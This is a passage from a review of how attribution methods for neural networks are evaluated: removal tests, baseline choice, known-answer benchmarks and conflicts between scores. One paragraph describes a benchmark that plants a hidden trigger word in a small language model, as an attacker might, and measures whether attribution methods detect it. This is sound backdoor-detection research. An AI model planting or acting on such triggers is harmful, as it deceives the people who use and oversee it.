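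Cai and colleagues identify one reason ROAR can underrate an attribution method, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so those with large negative attributions are removed last, even though they can be very informative. Suppose an upright stroke appears in handwritten 1s and 7s, and the classifier treats it as evidence for 1 and against 7. ROAR deletes the stroke from the 1s, where its attribution is positive, but leaves it in the 7s, where its attribution is negative. Any image that still contains the stroke must then be a 7. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removal makes a shared feature more informative in this way. The retrained network is then more accurate than expected, which makes the attribution method look worse than it is.

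They propose keeping the top features, removing the rest and retraining, as in the test that Hooker and colleagues had set aside. The extended version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), contains the full results. On handwritten digits, removing the top 90% of pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients left an accuracy of 97.02%, compared with 78.62% for random removal, so ROAR ranked the method far below random. Keeping only its top 10% gave 98.99%, close to the original 99.04%. Integrated Gradients had found pixels sufficient to recognise the digit, but ROAR scored it badly because the other pixels were also nearly sufficient.

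This also helps to explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in the original study. Both discard the sign of the attributions, so they don't leave strongly negative features behind. But the sign can't account for most of their lead, because when Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions of the ordinary methods and changed nothing else, those methods became only slightly better than random. The compact shape of the removed regions is a good candidate explanation for the fall to about 10% accuracy.

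The keeping test also has a weakness in how Cai and colleagues validate it. For theoretical reasons, they expect Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and they treat its first place as a sign that the test works. If they use that result to validate the test, they cannot also use it as evidence that Integrated Gradients is the best method. They also fill the removed pixels with the baseline value that Integrated Gradients uses, so the test and the method share a definition of a missing pixel, while the plain gradient has none.

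The test does not always favor Integrated Gradients, though. On a transformer, a more recent type of image network, the method performed hardly better than a random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel along its straight path from the baseline to the input. For $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, for example, Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features, although setting either one alone to zero changes the output from 0 to 1. They used a version of the test that retrains only the network's last layer, which makes it about 100 times faster and keeps the tested network closer to the one that the attributions describe.

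### How the baseline changes the winner

Retraining teaches a network to ignore a replacement value, but most deletion and insertion tests don't retrain. For them the choice of replacement matters even when the model is a simple sum. If a linear model has weights $w_i$ and the test replaces $x_i$ with $b_i$, the output falls by

$$w_i\,(x_i - b_i).$$

The method that ranks the features in order of this fall gets the best deletion score. With a baseline of zero, that order again puts $x_2$ first in the credit example, so gradient times input gets the best score. Picard and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.1 that, for any linear model and a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion (which sets one feature at a time to zero) all achieve the lowest possible deletion score.

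Now suppose the test adds uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of setting it to zero. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the output on average by $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ for $x_1$ and by $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for $x_2$. Now $x_1$ has the larger effect, and the plain gradient scores best. This is the idea behind Proposition 3.2, which states that the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) are the optimal methods under added uniform noise.

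However, Proposition 3.2 contains a sign error. In the appendix, Picard and colleagues define the deletion score as the sum of the model's outputs after each step, with lower scores being better. In this example, the added noise raises the output from 8 to 9.5 to 10 when features are removed in the gradient's order, for a score of 19.5. In the opposite order, the output goes from 8 to 8.5 to 10, for a score of 18.5, so the gradient's ranking scores worse under the paper's definition. The proof relies on a theorem about sums of products, but the sum to be minimised is smallest when the smallest weights come first, not the largest. The conclusion holds for the credit model if the score measures the size of the change in output instead of its level, which would be a sensible way to score a test with added noise.

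The proposition also differs from the experiments, where the uniform baseline replaces a pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it. Replacing a feature of the credit model this way lowers the output by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 4.5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ again ranks first.

None of this rescues the deletion test, because a constant baseline can change the winner without any noise. Suppose the average applicant is at $(0, 4)$ and the test replaces features with their averages. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by only 1, so the gradient wins under the ordinary rule that lower is better:

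| What the test does to a feature | Change from $x_1$ | Change from $x_2$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | −3 | −5 | Gradient times input |
| Sets it to the average, $(0, 4)$ | −3 | −1 | Gradient |
| Adds uniform noise | +1.5 | +0.5 | Gradient, if the size of the change counts |
| Replaces it with uniform noise | −1.5 | −4.5 | Gradient times input |

The formula also shows how a test can favour one method by accident. For a linear model, $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ is exactly the attribution that Integrated Gradients gives with baseline $b$. Integrated Gradients therefore gets the best possible deletion score if it uses the same constant baseline as the test, and may do worse if it uses a different one.

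### How large is the effect in real networks?

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using ResNet50, a standard image network, and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. When they changed only the baseline, the ranking of the methods changed markedly. The 11 baselines they describe include zero, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. Few people would choose some of them, such as scrambling an image's frequencies. But zero, the average and noise are all common in the literature, so a researcher could pick among them to favour a particular method.

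Across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, insertion's ranking of methods was much more stable than deletion's. Picard and colleagues then measured how unusual the images were at each step, using the distance between an image's internal representation in the network and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images.

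The difference follows from where each test starts. Deletion starts with an intact photograph, and a good ranking lowers the output before much of the image has been removed. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of baseline values. According to Picard and colleagues, it therefore favours methods that restore something recognisable in as few steps as possible. How quickly a method does this is a consistent property, which would explain the stable ranking, but it does not show whether the method identifies what the network used in the original photograph.

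Insertion was less stable on a transformer, tested with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations, while deletion was as unreliable as before. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score had given a more stable ranking in earlier work, but that ranking also changed with a wider choice of baselines. All these experiments used ImageNet classifiers, so they don't show how large the effect is for tables or text. The credit example shows only that it can occur there.

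### Can the model supply its own baseline?

Picard and colleagues propose that a good baseline should remove information without producing images too far from the training data. Among the familiar baselines, those that remove information most effectively also produce the images furthest from that data. Several of the familiar baselines also don't work as blank inputs, since ResNet50 often confidently predicted a class for images made entirely of the baseline.

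If an image generator instead fills the gap with something realistic, it can restore what the test was supposed to remove. In the example of the wolves and huskies, a classifier relies on snow in the background. If the test removes the snow, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so a method that correctly identified the snow as important gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues conclude that a baseline should not depend on the image under test.

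Instead, they derive the baseline from the model. They search for an image that makes all the activations in the network's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives no information. To keep the image from becoming too unnatural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only how the frequencies line up. Each network gets its own baseline image, and these images look quite different from one another. In their measurements, this baseline removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data.

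This improves on a grey square, but the evidence for it is limited. The search minimises the activations that produce the network's output, so a low output for the finished baseline image is almost guaranteed. The measurements on partly replaced images are more informative, because the search doesn't control those directly. They show that the baseline meets the two requirements, but not that it ranks attribution methods correctly. To show that, Picard and colleagues would need cases where they already knew the right ranking. They also acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible image.

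More fundamentally, many different inputs can carry no information for the model. Suppose the credit model is a network whose only internal activation is $3x_1 + x_2$, which is zero at both $(0, 0)$ and $(-1, 3)$. For the applicant at $(1, 5)$, replacing one feature at a time with its value from $(0, 0)$ lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks first. Using the values from $(-1, 3)$ lowers it by 6 and 2, so $x_1$ ranks first. The two baselines give opposite rankings, though neither carries any information for the model. Image networks usually have far more pixels than activations in the penultimate layer, so they leave similar freedom in choosing a baseline. Fixing the frequencies narrows the choice, but this is done to make the images look natural, not to match what a user wants to know.

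### Each baseline answers a different question

In the credit example, setting features to zero helps explain why the applicant scored 8 when someone with zeros in both columns would score 0. The difference is mainly due to $x_2$. Replacing them with the average applicant's values helps explain why her score is higher than the typical score of 4, which is mainly due to $x_1$. Nudging each feature slightly shows her how to raise her score, and $x_1$ again matters most. Filling in realistic values measures what a feature adds to the information already in the others. This makes it a poor tool for finding the snow in the wolf classifier, but it might suit a bank that wants to know whether it can stop collecting one of two overlapping measurements.

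A loan officer who has to justify the applicant's score against the typical one would have a reason to choose the average, while the applicant would have a reason to choose the nudge. Petsiuk, Hooker, Cai and Picard and their colleagues mention general motives such as trust and finding faults, but they don't specify a user or a decision for their tests, so the tests give no basis for this choice. Requiring a natural baseline doesn't settle it either, because applicants at $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ could both be real people in the bank's files, and the deletion test gives a different winner for each baseline.

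## What do tests with a known right answer measure?

Removal tests depend on a baseline, and nobody can check which baseline gives the true ranking, because nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary trained model. In a known-answer test, the builder designs the data, the model or both so that she knows the correct attribution, or how it must behave, before running any method. She also has to be sure that the model works as intended and choose a definition of importance.

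### Planting a feature in the data

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps predict the other. When they removed the objects, the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object network's fell to 9.7%, about chance level.

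An object's pixels should therefore get more attribution in the object network than in the scene network, and one of Yang and Kim's scores measures this difference. Another score uses only the scene network and measures how often a pasted object gets less attribution than the patch of scenery it covers. Among the methods that score pixels, GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, did best on the first score. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on the second, although the gradient did poorly on the first. Yang and Kim conclude that people should choose a method by the score that matters for their application.

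They also trained ten networks to classify scenes. The first was trained with a dog in every image of one kind of scene, the second with dogs in two kinds, and so on up to all ten. As more kinds of scene contain dogs, a dog helps less in identifying the scene, so its attribution should fall. To check this, they removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests. Accuracy dropped by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six kinds of scene, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. The dog's importance fell in one step instead of gradually, so the series mainly tests whether a method can distinguish between two groups of networks.

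### Can the model ignore the planted feature?

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network can always classify scenes by the scenery. Even if a dog appears in every bamboo forest and nowhere else, the network may recognise the bamboo and ignore the dog. A method that gives the dog no credit would then lose points for a correct answer. Yang and Kim's accuracy check partly answers this objection, but Zhou and colleagues note that it uses images unlike the training data, so accuracy may drop because the images are unfamiliar. The objection is weaker against the comparison between the object and scene networks, because scenery carries no information about the object.

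Zhou and colleagues had firmer evidence against a similar dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. The dataset's creators held that correct attributions should fall only on the background. But a network trained on these images was accurate when shown only the background, only the animal, or both, so nobody could say which of the two it used on a given picture.

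Their own test makes the original content of the images useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and reassign the labels at random, keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network and check that its accuracy is higher than it could be without the artefact.
4. Measure how much of the total attribution falls in the region $F$ where the artefact can appear:

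$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}.$$

Without the artefact, the best expected accuracy is the larger of $r$ and $1 - r$. With $r = 0.5$ that is 50%, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the artefact. The region must include every place where any artefact could appear, because a network can also learn from an artefact's absence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network may recognise a negative image by its empty top edge.

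Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: blur, a darkened centre, a colour shift, pixel noise and a watermark. They then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% of networks that passed 95% accuracy. No method consistently placed nearly all its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%. Methods often found a watermark when it was present but did worse on images where its absence determined the answer. LIME works by hiding parts of the image, so it cannot easily measure the effect of a watermark that is absent.

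In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The resulting network was over 97% accurate. Some researchers treat attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text, as attributions. The articles were the only useful words here, but they received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

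High accuracy proves that a network uses the artefact, but the network may also use other features. Suppose a network scores marked images at 10 and unmarked ones at −10, and adds between 0 and 1 point depending on the bird's colour. It always gets the label right, but the colour affects the score, so an accurate attribution must assign the colour some importance. An attribution that gives the artefact somewhat less than 100% is therefore not always wrong.

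### Writing the model by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give another example of a network that did not use the features its builders intended. They designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. A trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training data but used only the objects at the edge. They concluded that designing the data is not enough to ensure that a network uses the intended features, and set the weights of their next network themselves.

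This network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. Its first layers output 1 for a pixel whose red, green and blue values exactly match a target colour, and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matches for each colour, and the last step turns the counts into competing probabilities. With 17 layers and 675,033 weights, the network is comparable in size to a small trained one. Every pixel in a patch changes the count by the same amount, so the correct map marks all the patches evenly, with positive values for the colour being explained and negative values for its rivals. A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. This score combines the share of the attribution that falls on the patches with the share of the patches that the attribution covers.

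Methods often passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated Gradients passed with the images' background colour as its baseline and failed with black. LIME, which treats groups of neighbouring pixels as single features, passed or failed depending on which software formed the groups. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but failed when Zhang and colleagues also required the right sign.

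The background colour, which they describe as the true baseline, is correct only for the comparison they had in mind. In one version of the network, any unfamiliar colour produces erratic output. If black is such a colour, the background pixels help to explain why the output differs from that of a black image. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would then be correct to give those pixels some importance, but the test would still count this as an error.

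Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, use much smaller hand-built models, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test in software engineering isolates one function. In one, some features cancel the effect of others, as when a patient's normal temperature stops being reassuring because she has taken a drug against fever. In another, zero is a meaningful value, like a heart rate of zero. The table shows each method's mean squared error against the correct attributions, where lower is better:

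| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SHAP, by sampling orders | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| SHAP, by regression | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| LIME, without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

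All the methods explain a weighted sum correctly, but the method that works best when features cancel is not the one that works best when they interact. Gradient times input fails badly when a value of zero is meaningful, because multiplying by that zero always gives the feature an importance of zero.

These results may not carry over to trained networks. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the data with cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are exactly zero.

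The clearest success of XAI-Units was finding a fault in Captum, a popular software library. The fault was in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes the difference from a baseline output back through the network. On a model with features that could not affect the predicted class, this version gave those features large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalising step in a different place from the one DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended. After they corrected this, the error was zero. An engineer can use such a test to establish whether her tool follows its own design, even if the toy model resembles nothing she works on.

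### Computing the answer for a trained model

A builder can also let the model learn freely and work out the correct attributions afterwards. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) does this with XAI-Bench, a set of tables of artificial data drawn from known probability distributions. The Shapley formula uses the model's expected output when only some features are known. Real data rarely contain enough matching cases to estimate this well, but the builder can calculate it from a known distribution.

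Take the credit model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$, and suppose that both features are normally distributed with an average of zero, the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 5$ should expect $x_1$ to be 2.5, so the expected output is $3 \times 2.5 + 5 = 12.5$. Someone who knows only that $x_1 = 1$ should expect an output of 3.5. Averaging over both orders gives

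$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3.5 - 0) + (8 - 12.5)\big] = -0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(12.5 - 0) + (8 - 3.5)\big] = 8.5.$$

If the builder instead fills in unknown features independently, the answer is $(3, 5)$ again, and XAI-Bench supports both versions.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on data with this level of correlation and measured how closely each method's attributions correlated with the true Shapley values, where 1 is a perfect match. SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for correlated features, scored 0.930, ordinary SHAP 0.810 and LIME 0.711. SHAPR's lead is unsurprising, since it estimates those same values. On an artificial copy of a wine-quality dataset, SHAPR again matched the Shapley values best, at 0.945, but it came last on a version of ROAR, behind even random attributions. Tests against true Shapley values measure how well a method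 approximates them, which is useful to someone who has already decided that she wants Shapley values.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also take the answer from the trained model, but by a simpler rule. Their framework extends an earlier one based on computer-drawn birds with separate parts such as beaks and wings. The builder removes one part $S_j$, and the resulting change in the model's output is that part's true importance:

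$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

In artificial data, she can do this without leaving a strange hole in the image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the rule to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. In their framework, if the network has learned to rely on something it should ignore, the correct explanation includes it.

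### What counts as correct?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the truth about the model from the truth about how the data arose. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, judges explanations of a model against the truth about how the data arose. The test uses artificial tables with 20 features, of which only five or six determine the class. The correct attribution is each feature's value multiplied by its slope in the formula that generated the data. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, is gradient times input with a filter that suppresses directions in which the network's slopes are usually small. It agreed best with the correct ranking on all three tasks, although LIME came close on one and SHAP on another.

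However, if the network had learned the formula's scores, plain gradient times input would match the answer key almost perfectly. On the simplest task, its rank correlation with the key was only 0.521, and 30% of its attribution went to features that are not in the formula. The plain gradient is the network's exact slope, so the network does respond to those features. AGOP-IxG gave them only 7%, which is more accurate about the data but probably less accurate about the network. This filtering might suit a scientist, but it might hide evidence that an engineer looking for faults needs. Under ROAR, AGOP-IxG came last of five methods on a real dataset about incomes, though Katakam notes the differences were very small.

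Even when everyone agrees to describe the model, the answer still depends on the definition of importance. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, the definitions behind these tests give three different answers:

| Definition of the correct attribution | Answer |
|---|---|
| Value times slope, as in Katakam's test | $(1, 0)$ |
| Change in output when one feature is removed, as in the framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | $(1, 1)$ |
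| Shapley value, as in XAI-Bench | $(½, ½)$ |

Each definition of importance also gives odd-looking results in some cases. Zhou and colleagues mention a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so a test that removes one feature at a time gives both an importance of zero, even though the output depends on having at least one of them. The choice of definition may also explain part of the results in XAI-Units, where Integrated Gradients matched the answer key for interacting features and the Shapley methods did not. The Shapley methods might have matched a key that divided joint effects as the Shapley rule does.

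### Testing only how an explanation behaves

Some tests require only that an explanation change, or stay the same, under certain conditions, without specifying a full answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputing the attributions. An explanation of what the network has learned should then change, because randomizing the weights erases what it learned. Yang and Kim report that some methods produced maps that looked identical before and after. They saw something similar with Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, which outlined the dog in all ten scene networks whether or not the dog was useful.

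Failing this test is a bad sign for an engineer who wants to find faults, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't show what is wrong with them. But a map may also stay similar for a legitimate reason. If we replace the weights 3 and 1 in the credit model with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, gradient times input gives $(w_1, 5w_2)$ at $(1, 5)$, and $x_2$ still has the larger attribution in absolute value about 87% of the time. This is correct for the random model, because $x_2$ is five times as large as $x_1$ and so usually contributes more. Passing the test proves little, because a method that outputs fresh random numbers for every model would also pass.

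By contrast, stability tests check whether attributions stay nearly the same when the input changes in a way that hardly affects the output. Yang and Kim added a dog-shaped patch to scene images and adjusted its pixels until the network's output was almost the same as without it. They counted how often the attribution of that region changed by less than 10%. GradCAM and the gradient did well. In over 80% of the images, most of the other methods gave the patch much more attribution than the same region got without it. Yang and Kim took this as a reason to doubt multiplying attributions by the input.

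Their conclusion assumes that if the output stays the same, the reasons for it do too. In the credit model, moving the applicant from $(1, 5)$ to $(2, 2)$ leaves her score at 8, but $x_1$ now contributes 6 instead of 3 and $x_2$ contributes 2 instead of 5. Gradient times input correctly reflects this change, so it would fail a stability test, while the gradient would pass because it is $(3, 1)$ at both points.

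Restricting the test to tiny changes avoids this example but doesn't fully solve the problem. Lee and colleagues describe a model that outputs zero until $x$ reaches 100 and then rises with $x$. A small step across 100 barely changes the output, but the slope jumps from 0 to 1. This jump may be the most useful thing for a borrower to know, because raising $x$ helps her only above 100. An auditor who compares explanations of nearly identical cases, however, might reasonably prefer a steadier method. A method that returned the same numbers for every input would get a perfect stability score, so stability is useful only alongside evidence that the attributions are right.

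### When does a planted feature stand for a real goal?

The watermark in Zhou and colleagues' test closely matches the auditor's problem of a mark on an X-ray. They describe a cancer detector trained on images from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. If only the centre stamps its images with the time, the network can learn to rely on the stamp instead of the tissue. The altered articles in the beer reviews resemble the message headers that Ribeiro and colleagues found their newsgroup classifier relying on.

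XAI-Units includes a comparable test for language models. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to give a fixed response whenever a certain word appears in the prompt, as an attacker might to plant a hidden trigger. For the version that responded more reliably, deleting one word at a time put all the attribution on the trigger word, while Integrated Gradients put only 4% there. For the other version, no method put more than 8% on it. Someone screening models for hidden triggers could use these numbers, but would also want to know how often the methods raise false alarms on clean models.

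By contrast, nobody needs to know why a network predicts that orange is the most common colour, or which parts of an invented formula determine a class. The builders chose these tasks because they make the answer easy to calculate. Such tests can expose a broken method or a wrong setting, but a high score doesn't show that the method would help with any particular decision. The bamboo-forest dogs are an intermediate case. They resemble a spurious feature, but Yang and Kim chose them to control how informative an object was, and their scores compare average attributions and don't measure whether anybody would notice the problem.

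Even a test with a realistic watermark is useful to only some users. The share of attribution in a region ignores the sign, so it can show an auditor which regions the model uses but not help a borrower work out which way to move a feature. It also doesn't measure whether a person or a search procedure would find the fault. SHAP gave watermarks more attribution when the text was larger, although people most need help with marks that they would otherwise miss.

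Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train models that must use a known feature and check whether their chosen method highlights it. An auditor could tie this test to her data and her decision by adding the kind of stamp she worries about to her own X-rays. But if she already suspects a particular stamp, she can compare the model's predictions with and without it, as Zhou and colleagues point out. She needs an attribution method for the artefacts she hasn't thought of, which she cannot plant in a test.

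## Do benchmark scores agree with one another, and do they predict usefulness?

An auditor who cannot plant every artefact she worries about may simply choose the attribution method with the best published scores. Before relying on those scores, she could check whether different scores for faithfulness favour about the same methods, and whether methods that score well are more useful for the task she has in mind. The scores agree poorly with one another. There is less evidence on whether they predict usefulness, but most of it suggests that they do not.

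### How far do methods contradict each other?

People want scores partly because feature-importance methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of them said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The researchers hope better evaluation scores could help practitioners recognise the reliable explanation when two conflict.

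Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, measured the disagreement in genomics. They used models that predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that regulates genes, will bind to a stretch of DNA. For five of these proteins and three kinds of model, they ran five methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and ISM, which changes letters of the sequence and records the effect on the output. They compared how the methods ranked the positions in each sequence. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for LIME and ISM. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and a method called the Categorical Jacobian was slightly negative.

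These correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement that matters to a biologist. Motifs are usually shorter than 20 letters, so most positions in a long sequence may hardly affect the prediction, and two methods can rank those positions differently without disagreeing about anything important. Zhou, Huang and Li therefore also compared each method's top 20 positions, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The best-matched pair, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, scored 0.494. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions score 13/27, or 0.48, so this pair may share about 13 of its top 20 positions, although Zhou, Huang and Li take the score to mean that the methods agree on fewer than half. The other pairs share fewer positions than this one.

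Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different properties of the same model, as in the credit example. But a biologist who runs only one method won't notice that her result depends on which method she chose. Zhou, Huang and Li used a language model to read 3,575 genomics papers, and it identified 86% of them as using a single method.

Zhou, Huang and Li also checked the attributions against motif positions confirmed by experiments. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif, the overlap between the region with the most attribution and the true motif was typically more than 0.5. For MAX, which they had also chosen as an easy case, it was typically only 0.2 to 0.4. For SP1 and TBP it was close to zero in most sequences, and on one model all the methods also got deletion scores close to 1, which is about as bad as possible. They conclude that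 no method reliably found what the model used.

The results for SP1 and TBP may have another explanation. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. A model could predict binding from the overall mix of letters, in which case changing a short list of positions would not lower its output quickly, however faithful the list was. Attributions outside the motif might be correct about such a model but would still mislead a biologist looking for binding sites.

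### Do scores agree about which method is best?

Software toolkits such as OpenXAI (2022) and Quantus (2023) collect many evaluation scores, so a researcher can easily compute several for the same attributions. She has to decide what to do when the scores conflict.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, studied such conflicts with a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 methods and 20 scores to ordinary images, three-dimensional medical images and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Eleven scores are meant to measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes, and three measure complexity, meaning how many features an explanation spreads its attribution over. The table shows how some of the methods ranked on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

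| Method | Deletion | Pixel flipping | Insertion | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Average of all 11 faithfulness ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 7.5 |
| LRP Attention | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 17 | 7.5 |
| LRP | 11 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 12.5 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 14.7 |

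Infidelity compares the change in output after the input is disturbed with the change the attributions imply. Sufficiency measures whether inputs with the same explanation get the same label. LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, ranks first on sufficiency but eleventh or worse on every other faithfulness score. LRP Attention, a version for transformers, ranks first on three scores but last on sufficiency. Integrated Gradients ranks first on deletion but tenth on pixel flipping, although both tests remove pixels in order of attribution and differ only in details.

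The scores agree slightly more than they would by chance. On ResNet50, where 14 of the methods apply, the ranks that different faithfulness scores gave the same method had an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with about 4.0 for random ranks. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the spread was significantly smaller than chance for each method, network and image dataset. The spread in faithfulness ranks was significantly smaller in 44% of cases on average, although a test on only 11 ranks can easily miss moderate agreement. Agreement was always significant for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and never for occlusion.

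The three complexity scores agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they are right. The scores treat every pixel separately and are better for maps that mark few pixels. They therefore rated GradCAM's maps as complex, although these usually show one compact patch that a person can take in at a glance. Agreement between scores doesn't show that they are right, because they can all have the same flaw.

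Klein and colleagues propose computing many scores, averaging the ranks, and reporting how much the scores disagree. This prevents a researcher from choosing only the score that favours her method. But six of the 11 faithfulness scores remove or restore features in order of attribution, so the average depends heavily on this kind of test. Someone who cares about sufficiency, for example, has no reason to count it six times.

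Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it is among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. This holds for ordinary and three-dimensional images, but on point clouds its average rank is eighth of 14 for both faithfulness and robustness. LATEC also contradicts ROAR's clearest result, that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the other methods. When Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad or VarGrad to other methods, they found no substantial improvement in faithfulness.

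In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (2024), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues also found low correlations between most scores, on eight image datasets. They calculated these correlations for one method at a time and then averaged them. The averages show whether a method that does well on an image by one score also does well on it by another, but they don't directly show whether the two scores rank the methods in the same order. They also found that different replacement values gave fairly similar results, with correlations on ImageNet between 0.54 and 0.92. Because these correlations don't directly compare methods, this finding is compatible with Picard and colleagues' finding that the baseline changes the order of the methods.

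To rank the methods, Gevaert and colleagues compared each one with random attributions. On larger images, some scores favoured methods that produce coarse maps, such as GradCAM and LIME, and others favoured methods that produce fine-grained maps, such as DeepLIFT. One score measures how much of the top attribution falls on a patch added to make the network misclassify the image. It favoured coarse maps, perhaps because it treats every pixel in the patch as equally important. A method that correctly marked the few pixels responsible for the error would lose points.

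Scores also conflict on tabular data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in absent features. No version was best on every score. Versions that concentrated attribution on few features did better on insertion, but their attributions changed more when the input changed slightly. Versions with more stable attributions did better on deletion.

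### Do rankings carry over to other data?

A benchmark's ranking also may not hold for a practitioner's own data and model. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT but takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of images by most scores. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score. The networks differed too, so it is not clear whether the data or the network caused the reversal.

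Whether a method passes even a basic check can depend on the dataset. One such check replaces a network's weights with random numbers. The XRAI method passed this check on MNIST, where its inventors had tried it, but failed on other datasets.

Klein and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, that rankings usually generalise across datasets and networks. The choice of images helps reconcile the two studies. LATEC's image datasets consist of photographs, aerial pictures and retina scans, and it tests the same three network designs on each. Gevaert and colleagues' images range from tiny grey digits to full-size photographs, and they too found fewer differences among the three datasets of larger images. Klein and colleagues' rankings also changed substantially between images and point clouds. LIME, which came last or nearly last for faithfulness on ordinary images, had the best average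 rank on point clouds. Someone with ordinary photographs and a standard network can therefore put some trust in a ranking from similar data, but a bank with a table of loan applications has much less reason to rely on these rankings.

### Do the scores predict how well people do?

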